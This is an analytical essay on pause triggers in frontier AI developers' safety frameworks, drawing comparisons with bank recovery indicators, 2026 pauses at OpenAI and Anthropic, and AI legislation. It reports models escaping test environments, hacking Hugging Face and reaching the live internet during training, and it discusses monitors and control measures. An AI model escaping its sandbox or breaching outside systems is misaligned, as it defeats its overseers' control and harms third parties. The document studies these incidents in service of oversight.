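The procedure for changing the framework became less demanding too. The 2023 version required a team that wanted a change to propose new wording and summarize the evidence for and against it. The 2025 version requires a review and recommendation from an internal safety group but does not mention evidence against the change. In both versions, the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

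The public had some warning of the 2025 change. In an update for the Paris AI summit that February, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was refining its risk thresholds, and it published the new framework 67 days later. Outsiders could not comment on the wording before publication. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties in California and the EU, OpenAI promises to publish material changes to that document, with reasons, within 30 days after making them. A bank needs its supervisor's agreement to make changes.

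In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

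This rewrite may make the rules stricter. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing required. That would add roughly $720,000 a day to the training run in the earlier example, which uses $3.6 million of computing a day. A rule that froze the framework during a breach would be harmful if it also blocked improvements like this one.

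### Were the early thresholds simply wrong?

Companies wrote their first thresholds when they had little experience of testing for these dangers, so some were bound to be poor. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings because they had no practical role in its work. It also stopped testing safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now considers flawed. A filter may block an ordinary test question but let through one from a determined attacker. The mostly critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", but it calls the 2025 structure more sensible.

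Anthropic had similar trouble with its first policy, which called for tests to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In one area the company had not designed its tests to establish such a margin, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. If it had kept the rule unchanged, it would have had to claim a margin it could not reliably measure.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve published frameworks it examined provide for updates. This is sensible, and the EBA likewise requires annual updates. But a developer that finds a flaw in a threshold still has to decide whether to tighten or loosen it. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer could lower the threshold, assume the model has crossed it, or remove it. Anthropic says it put the relevant safeguards in place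 as a precaution when it was unsure about existing thresholds, but it chose to promise less for future models.

### Rules for amending a trigger

A developer should be able to tighten a trigger immediately, but loosening one should take longer. To tell the two apart, the developer can use both the old and new rules to rescore every model it tested in the past year. If any model would have breached the old rule but not the new one, the change loosens the trigger. Removing the action attached to a breach also counts as loosening, regardless of the scores.

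The developer should publish the full text of any loosening at least 60 days before it takes effect. The wait does little harm when no model is near the threshold, but if a faulty threshold has already stopped the training run in the earlier example, 60 days of idle chips would cost $216 million. A notice period alone is also easy to get around. If time horizons double every four months, a developer whose models have reached 22 hours can expect to pass a 32-hour threshold in a little over 60 days. It could give notice immediately and raise the threshold before its models pass it.

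For this reason, an outside party should have to agree as well, such as a government supervisor or, until one exists, an independent auditor. Three people reviewing the request for a month at $500 an hour would cost about $240,000, which is less than the cost of two hours of the example training run. The loss of control would matter more to the developer than the fee, since it would have to show commercially sensitive test results to people who could refuse its request. These reviewers might be too cautious, because the public would blame them for approving a bad change but would hardly notice a needless pause, or they might be too lenient. There may also be too few of them. Anthropic argues that there are no well-established organizations to review its risk reports more widely.

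The published comparison should show what happened to each old commitment. Anthropic's list of versions links to marked-up copies of 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0, which changed the most. Marking up a complete rewrite helps little because nearly every line is different. A table would work better, with each old commitment in one column and its replacement, or the word "dropped", in the next. The comparison should also include the rescored results. Under that requirement, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to show that its measured risk fell only because of the new assumption. The work would take a few days of staff time, and listing what it had dropped would embarrass the developer. Some test details would have to stay confidential, so the outside party should see a complete version.

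Finally, the developer should not loosen a trigger while a breach is open. The ban should begin at the warning level, because the developer may have had months to prepare a change by the time a breach occurs. In the invented developer's schedule, the 32-hour threshold would be locked once a model reached 11 hours, about six months before a model would reach 32 hours at the expected pace. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have replaced its AI research threshold two weeks after reporting that crossing it was hard to rule out.

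This rule does more harm than the others when the threshold is wrong. A change of test tasks alone can push a model over a threshold, as in the GPT-5 example, and the developer would then be stuck in a breach that gave no new information about the model. The outside party should therefore be able to approve an urgent correction if the developer can demonstrate a specific error, such as a faulty test. A developer that wanted to loosen the trigger for another reason, such as a rival's release or an approaching launch date, would have to resolve the breach first.

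Locks also affect what a developer is willing to promise. A company that expects a threshold to be hard to change may set it very high or describe it vaguely. The EBA can require a supervisor's consent to changes partly because a breach leads the bank only to decide whether to act. A quick and trusted way to correct mistakes matters more when a trigger stops work automatically, and few developers would volunteer for a lock without one.

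## What AI developers have promised, and what set off the pauses of 2026

Locking a trigger helps only if the trigger commits the developer to a definite action, and few published frameworks include such a commitment. When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026, it was usually after an incident or because their managers thought it wise. Only one pause clearly followed from a threshold the company had already published.

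### The clauses in force

In December 2025, METR checked twelve frameworks for pause clauses. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Six had both, and only Cohere's had neither. The count included the version of Anthropic's policy that still included a promise to pause.

The table gives the main clauses from five developers and a narrower rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The entries for Meta and Amazon follow the wording METR quoted.

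| Developer and rule | Indicator | Threshold | Action | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's lead over rivals | Both significant | Delay development and release as needed | Anthropic | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of the lead |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tests of biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | "High" | Withhold release | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
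| | The same | "Critical" | Stop development that lacks adequate safeguards | The same | The same standard, applied during development |
| OpenAI, monitoring rule | Alerts from automated monitoring | Likely violation of a critical security boundary | Pause the activity | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Tests against critical capability levels | Levels described in words, with an alert below each | Withhold external release | Google DeepMind | The remaining risk is acceptable |
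| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Ability to enable specific catastrophic scenarios | "Critical" risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Stop development | Meta | Measures that reduce the risk |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Tests of weapons, cyber and automated-research capabilities | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Apply safeguards, and withhold release without them | Amazon | Safeguards in place |

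Whether Anthropic's clause applies depends on the company's lead over its competitors as well as on its own models. Dario Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a "significant" lead means half a year, the clause will seldom apply. A bank with a similar rule would have to raise capital only while it was stronger than its rivals.

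Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, promises more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. For now, he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Outsiders cannot measure what a company believes, so this promise cannot serve as a trigger.

Meta's clause is the plainest, since the company says it will "stop development". But the clause applies only when Meta cannot mitigate the risk, so development could continue as long as Meta expected to find a remedy. METR found no condition for halting development in Amazon's framework. METR also quotes xAI's framework, which describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

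Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees the decisions, but the leadership can reject the group's advice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. These reviews need no indicator because the model stays at its current stage until it passes. They offer less protection against a danger that arises within a stage, such as a model escaping its test environment during training.

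The monitoring rule addresses that kind of danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the monitoring system pages three teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is close to a pause by default, because continuing requires evidence that nothing is wrong. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post and can drop it without anyone's consent.

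OpenAI's latest promise is much less definite. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches, a blog sceptical of both companies, points out that the post specifies no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

### How the frameworks scored

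In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

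Part of their standard closely resembles the pairing of capability tests with safeguard indicators. Under it, a developer should have a "key risk indicator" to measure the danger and a "key control indicator" to measure the protection against it. Once the model reaches the risk threshold, the protection must reach a matching threshold, and if it cannot, the developer should pause until it can.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

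| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because developers can copy governance practices from older industries but are still inventing ways to analyze AI risks. The median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, and the invented developer in the earlier schedule could not have operated without such an officer. In risk analysis, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, so even the best framework provides little basis for checking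 whether a threshold is in the right place.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. This is compatible with METR's count, because a framework can contain a pause clause that the company is free to ignore. EU banks also have discretion, but they must report every breach and justify any decision not to act.

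The scores measure only what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring required judgment. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so a company could fairly dispute whether all 65 criteria matter. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy the company replaced two months later.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The pauses of 2026 give some evidence of what the companies do in practice. The table for OpenAI starts in July, with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the July and August measures in its August post.

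| When | What set it off | Published threshold involved? | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face break-in | No | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by job | Each job meets new security controls |
| From 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Yes | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Varied by job; much of it still paused on 18 August | Each job meets the requirements |
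| August | The break-in, the Astra finding and rapid research progress | Partly | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| August | The same | Partly | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs about the model's behavior and the safeguards |
| From 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | No | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
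| Autumn | Management judgment after internal tests | None cited | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | OpenAI's safety standards |

OpenAI gave the restart date of its largest run in *Path to Astra*, a September post. It also moved engineers to security work. According to BusinessToday's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the break-in.

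The table's information on Anthropic combines a Reuters report carried by Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, with details from Tech Trenches. The August entry comes from Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| When | What set it off | Published threshold involved? | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
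|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Judgment that Mythos was too dangerous for the public | None cited | General release of Mythos | About four months | Unclear |
| August | Models had breached outside systems during tests | No | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Unclear |
| From November | Management's wish to improve security and alignment | No | Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
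| Autumn | Apparently management judgment | None cited | Full internal use of a frontier model | Unclear | Unclear |
| Autumn | Judgment that filters against misuse needed work | None cited | General release of some newer models | Open-ended | Better filters |
| From 30 November | A model that advances the frontier finishes training | No danger threshold | Use of that model to make its successors more capable | 14 days | The period ends |

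Of the twelve entries, three followed incidents and five came from management judgment. Two of OpenAI's August measures had mixed causes, the 14-day wait is a standing rule, and only the halt on Astra work followed directly from a published threshold. Counting OpenAI's August measures as one pause would change the totals, but incidents and judgment would still account for most of the list.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

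OpenAI had published its Critical threshold for cybersecurity well over a year before Astra approached it. Fiegerman (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* that a model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the threshold, and paused those parts of its work on the model that did not meet its strengthened security requirements.

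Several facts suggest that the trigger worked. OpenAI linked the Astra pause to a test result, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The company acted while the finding was still uncertain, as a cautious reading of a threshold requires. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at this threshold, and the company had never before paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI also accepted a delay to a model it was eager to sell.

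Resuming depended on safeguards, as it should for a capability that will not go away. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people would be unable to proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, without ever having claimed that the model had become less capable.

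There is also evidence that Astra was not a complete success. Some training and evaluation continued because that work already met the new requirements. Fortune described a commitment to pause development, which would suggest a broader halt. However, the framework's own summary calls for safeguards during development, so work that had them could continue under that wording.

OpenAI also had to work out much of its response as it went. It defined its stricter security requirements in the weeks after the break-in, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met them. A good bank recovery plan works out how to sell a subsidiary before the bank reaches its capital threshold.

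The threshold's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI had already stopped many risky jobs in July, and by August journalists and officials were watching closely. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Nobody can know whether the same test result would have stopped the work without the incident and the scrutiny.

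Astra is still the closest example from 2026 of a published trigger working as written. The trigger was more advisory than automatic, because OpenAI itself decided whether the evidence was strong enough, which jobs to stop and when to restart them.

### What the other pauses add

The September pause is a better example of a fast alarm. During training, a model exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet addresses and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, states that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

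The August monitoring rule asks staff to pause only the activity behind an alert. The 11-day halt across the company's most capable models went much further, so management must have decided on it separately. But the early alert allowed management to make that decision while the run was still in progress.

OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, which would have left ample time to stop them. This result probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI built the new safeguards after learning what went wrong in this incident. Its detection of the September escape is stronger evidence, because that escape was new.

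One clear advantage of management judgment over a threshold is that it can respond to a problem nobody listed. Global News reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining even though there had been no incident or credible concern that one had occurred. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A trigger based on serious incidents would not have started that work.

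But a company that slows down voluntarily can also choose to slow down very little. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry. A simple calculation suggests that the wait delays the company's research very little, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose that the previous model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.9 times as fast. Over 14 days, the company loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of unaided research (14 × 0.2), which it can make up in about a day and a half with the new model. After a 90-day wait, catching up would take about nine and a half days. Both figures would be larger if new models were much better at research than their predecessors.

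The delay is meant to do more than slow research. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, while alignment, security and safety work can use the model from the first day. This gives the company two weeks to look for hidden faults before the model can affect its successors. The weakness is that the wait ends after two weeks even if nobody has determined whether the model has such faults, although Anthropic may lengthen it over time. A required safety review, like the ones OpenAI has between stages, would make the two weeks more useful.

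OpenAI's leaders have also described slowing down as a choice for management. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September the company could pace its development, perhaps together with other laboratories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

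### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

A company that announces a pause is usually the only source for what it had planned, when it stopped and when it started again. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. If a run was already late for technical reasons and the company announced the delay as a pause, the public could not tell.

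There is some independent reason to believe that Anthropic did move the date. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company filed a Form S-1, the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Tech Trenches reports, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next base model by over a month to protect the weights better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors.

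The filing is good evidence that the delay happened, but weaker evidence of why. It mentioned protection against theft, whereas the essay also gave alignment as a reason, though these explanations are compatible. Investors needed to know about the cost to the business, so the company did not have to show in the filing that the model would be any safer in January.

The cost is even harder to check. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. At the earlier example's rate of $3.6 million a day, a two-week stop would cost about $50 million and an 11-day stop about $40 million if all the chips stood idle, which they may not have. A company loses far less if it moves its chips to another model during a pause, and outsiders cannot see whether it did.

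Amodei points instead to the lost time, arguing that six weeks is substantial when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If models' time horizons double every four months, those of rivals' models would grow by about 27% in six weeks. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new models to sell during the delay. Its shares rose sharply on the day of the announcement, but that does not settle how much the delay hurt the company. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock by the end of that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

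Outside evaluators could learn much more from a company's internal records than they could from filings. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing data and interviewing staff, but its task was to measure the pace of research. The review also ended before November, when pretraining had been due to start. An evaluator who stayed could easily confirm whether a run had begun, because pretraining a frontier model uses many chips for a long time.

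On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, as each assessment requires. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it would presumably notice if the run stopped.

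They are more limited in what they can tell the public. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they will get less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

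A bank supervisor can demand the records behind a recovery plan, while these evaluators work under agreements that the company signed voluntarily. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and the case could eventually make internal records public. Those records would help establish what happened, but a lawsuit is much too slow for checking a pause while it is in force.

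The 14-day wait is the hardest of Anthropic's measures to verify, because the model is running throughout. Someone has to decide whether each job is permitted safety work or forbidden capabilities work, and many jobs could plausibly be either. A better method of training a model to follow instructions, for example, might make it both safer and more useful. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches found no statement that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of the jobs. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

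An evaluator could check for forbidden research during the 14-day wait by sampling the company's records. Suppose the company records 10,000 jobs on the new model in that time, and the evaluator reads 200 of them chosen at random. If 2% of the jobs were forbidden research, the evaluator would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.2%, or 20 jobs, were forbidden, the chance would fall to about 33%. Twenty very large jobs could still do a lot to improve the next model, so the evaluator should make jobs that used more computing power more likely to be sampled.

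For a delayed training run, the company could give an evaluator the planned start date and the reasons for any change before it announced them. The evaluator could then confirm the original date, the actual start and how the chips were used in between, without revealing the model's design. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that when Anthropic floated the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, it said companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. One of the critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. A confirmed start date would address his doubt better than another essay would, but only if the company could not dismiss the evaluator for an unfavorable finding.

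## Making the triggers legally binding

An evaluator who works inside an AI company by agreement can report that the company ignored its own trigger, but cannot make it pause. A bank supervisor can intervene if a bank's condition gets bad enough. But EU law does not oblige a bank to act when it breaches a recovery indicator, so the indicator's force has to come from the surrounding rules.

### What gives bank indicators their force

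Some of the indicators' force comes from the duty to have them, so a bank cannot avoid scrutiny of its thresholds by not setting any. The Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive requires member states to allow fines of up to 10% of annual turnover for a bank that fails to draw up, maintain or update its recovery plan, and up to €5 million for the individuals responsible.

The supervisor must also assess the plan, normally within six months. If the supervisor finds serious deficiencies, the bank has two months to submit a revised plan, or three with an extension. If the revised plan still has them, the supervisor can order specific changes to the plan and, as a last resort, to the business, such as taking less risk. The bank in the worked example would therefore struggle to defend a threshold of 9.6% when it needs four months to raise capital. It would also need the supervisor's agreement to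 lower the threshold later.

Under the directive as adopted in 2014, the supervisor can also intervene when a bank breaches its capital requirements or is likely to soon, and can order managers to carry out measures from their own recovery plan. The directive gives 1.5 percentage points above the minimum requirement as one possible trigger. Suppose the example bank's 9.5% requirement includes a 2.5% buffer, so that its minimum is 7%. The supervisor could then step in at 8.5%, while the bank's own threshold is 11.0%. If the bank loses 0.25 points a month, it has ten months after reaching its own threshold to choose a remedy before the supervisor can impose one.

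Managers have more reason to listen to a supervisor with such powers. FINMA could not fine Credit Suisse, and after the crisis it asked for the power to fine banks.

A good AI law would need equivalents for all of this. It would require developers to have a trigger, require someone outside the company to judge the threshold and agree to any changes, and give someone the power to stop a developer that carried on after reaching it.

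### What current AI law requires

| Rules | Must the firm have a trigger? | Who judges the threshold? | Could the firm lawfully ignore its own trigger? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank rules | Yes | The supervisor | Yes, if it reports the breach and explains its decision | 10% of turnover, for failings in the plan |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, under the Code | The developer, though the AI Office can challenge it | Not once it has judged the risk unacceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
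| California SB 53 | It must describe thresholds, but need not promise to pause | The developer | Not if the trigger is in its legal framework, but it can amend that | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | The developer | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | As in California | Civil penalties |
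| White House accord | No | The company | Yes | None |

On paper, the European Commission's Code is stricter than the bank rules, which let a bank carry on after a breach. A developer that follows the Code defines measurable levels of risk in advance and sets criteria for when a risk is acceptable. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

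But the developer decides whether its criteria are met. Suppose the invented developer has told the AI Office that at least 95% of its model's internal actions must reach a monitor. If the share fell to 94%, the developer could argue that other safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and change the criterion. It would not need the AI Office's agreement first, though the Office could object afterwards. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. Its power over a training run in California whose product never reaches Europe is much less certain.

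For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, which is more than the training run in the earlier example would lose if its chips sat idle for a year. A developer that expected a fine close to the maximum would therefore expect to lose far more by ignoring a breach than by stopping for ten days.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework and follow it. California's attorney general can enforce any promise to stop that the framework includes. But a developer may set its thresholds wherever it likes and write only that it "may consider" a pause. It can also keep its firmer promises in another document. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI also has a separate document about its legal duties. SB 53 does not require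 a developer to follow a trigger that appears only in its voluntary policy.

Amending the framework is easy too, because the developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer whose model breached a threshold on Monday could raise the threshold on Tuesday, keep training, and tell the public a month later. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than seven hours of idle chips would cost in the example run. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals the cost of 20 hours.

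Illinois has gone slightly further with SB 315, which thezvi, in *AI #170*, describes as a variation on the California and New York laws with a third-party audit added. An auditor may well catch a developer that breaks a clear promise but will pass one whose promise is vague.

The White House accord creates no legal duty. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. A signatory that lied to customers about following the accord might face a deceptive-practices claim over the lie, but not over the training. Voluntary arrangements can also lapse without notice. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for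 testing before release, a first for a major model.

### Powers to stop a developer

The US government has already stopped AI models without a predefined trigger. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department had to use an export law to temporarily hold back the company's Mythos and Fable models, which Representative Ted Lieu found embarrassing (Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*, 2026). Developers cannot prepare for such orders because they do not know in advance which findings will lead to one or what would lift it.

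Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies would also need an incident procedure with steps ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down. The bill would ensure that developers could carry out a pause, but it would not specify when they must do so.

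The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same month, comes closest to bank supervision. Large developers would publish frameworks with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and auditors would check each year that the developers followed them. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department, who would judge whether the framework, if followed perfectly, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary wary of the bill, describes these tiers. None of the state laws has an equivalent to the licensed assessors' review.

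The Commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. An earlier discussion draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even the maximum fine for a single violation would cost less than leaving the example's chips idle, so the power to order a stop would matter more than the fine.

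Anthropic circulated a narrower bill in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and that no other federal agency could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

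Both bills allow a model to be stopped only when danger is imminent, which is too late for a pause trigger. The hypothetical developer's monitoring failure harmed nobody, and no judge would have found that 50 people were about to die. A bank supervisor with an equally narrow power could not act until a bank run had started.

A better reserve power would let an agency enforce the developer's own plan. If the developer breached a trigger that the agency had accepted, and neither took the listed action nor gave a convincing reason for not taking it, the agency could order that action. The agency would have to prove only that the breach had occurred and that the developer lacked an adequate reason for not acting, not that a catastrophe was coming. EU supervisors can similarly order a bank to use its own recovery plan.

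### Amodei's proposal

Amodei asks for more in his November essay than his company did in its October draft. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wants frontier legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of the frontier. Risk assessments would take place whenever a company started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Amodei also wants government to be able to block training, internal use, or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable, for example because a model has reached a capability threshold while its safeguards lag behind.

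In that case, the law itself would contain a pause trigger paired with a safeguard indicator, as SaferAI's scoring recommends. But the essay does not specify the thresholds. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because no one can assess the risks well.

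Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Two of his colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that deciding model by model will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The worry seems reasonable, since METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270. A regulator could reduce the problem by treating an unclear result as a breach, but it would then have to defend stopping models that might be safe.

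Amodei's speed limit avoids much of this difficulty. For 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to make future ones more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The trigger is automatic, so nobody has to establish that the model is dangerous. But someone has to decide what "significantly" means. Suppose the law exempts any model less than 50% more capable than the one before it. A company could make three improvements of 40% each, for a total gain of 174%, and never wait. Measuring each model against the last one that went through a full wait would close this loophole, because the second improvement would bring the gain to 96%.

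Lifland calls the waiting period promising but too short. In his group's model, applying it to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. By the same method, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model probably understates this figure slightly. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

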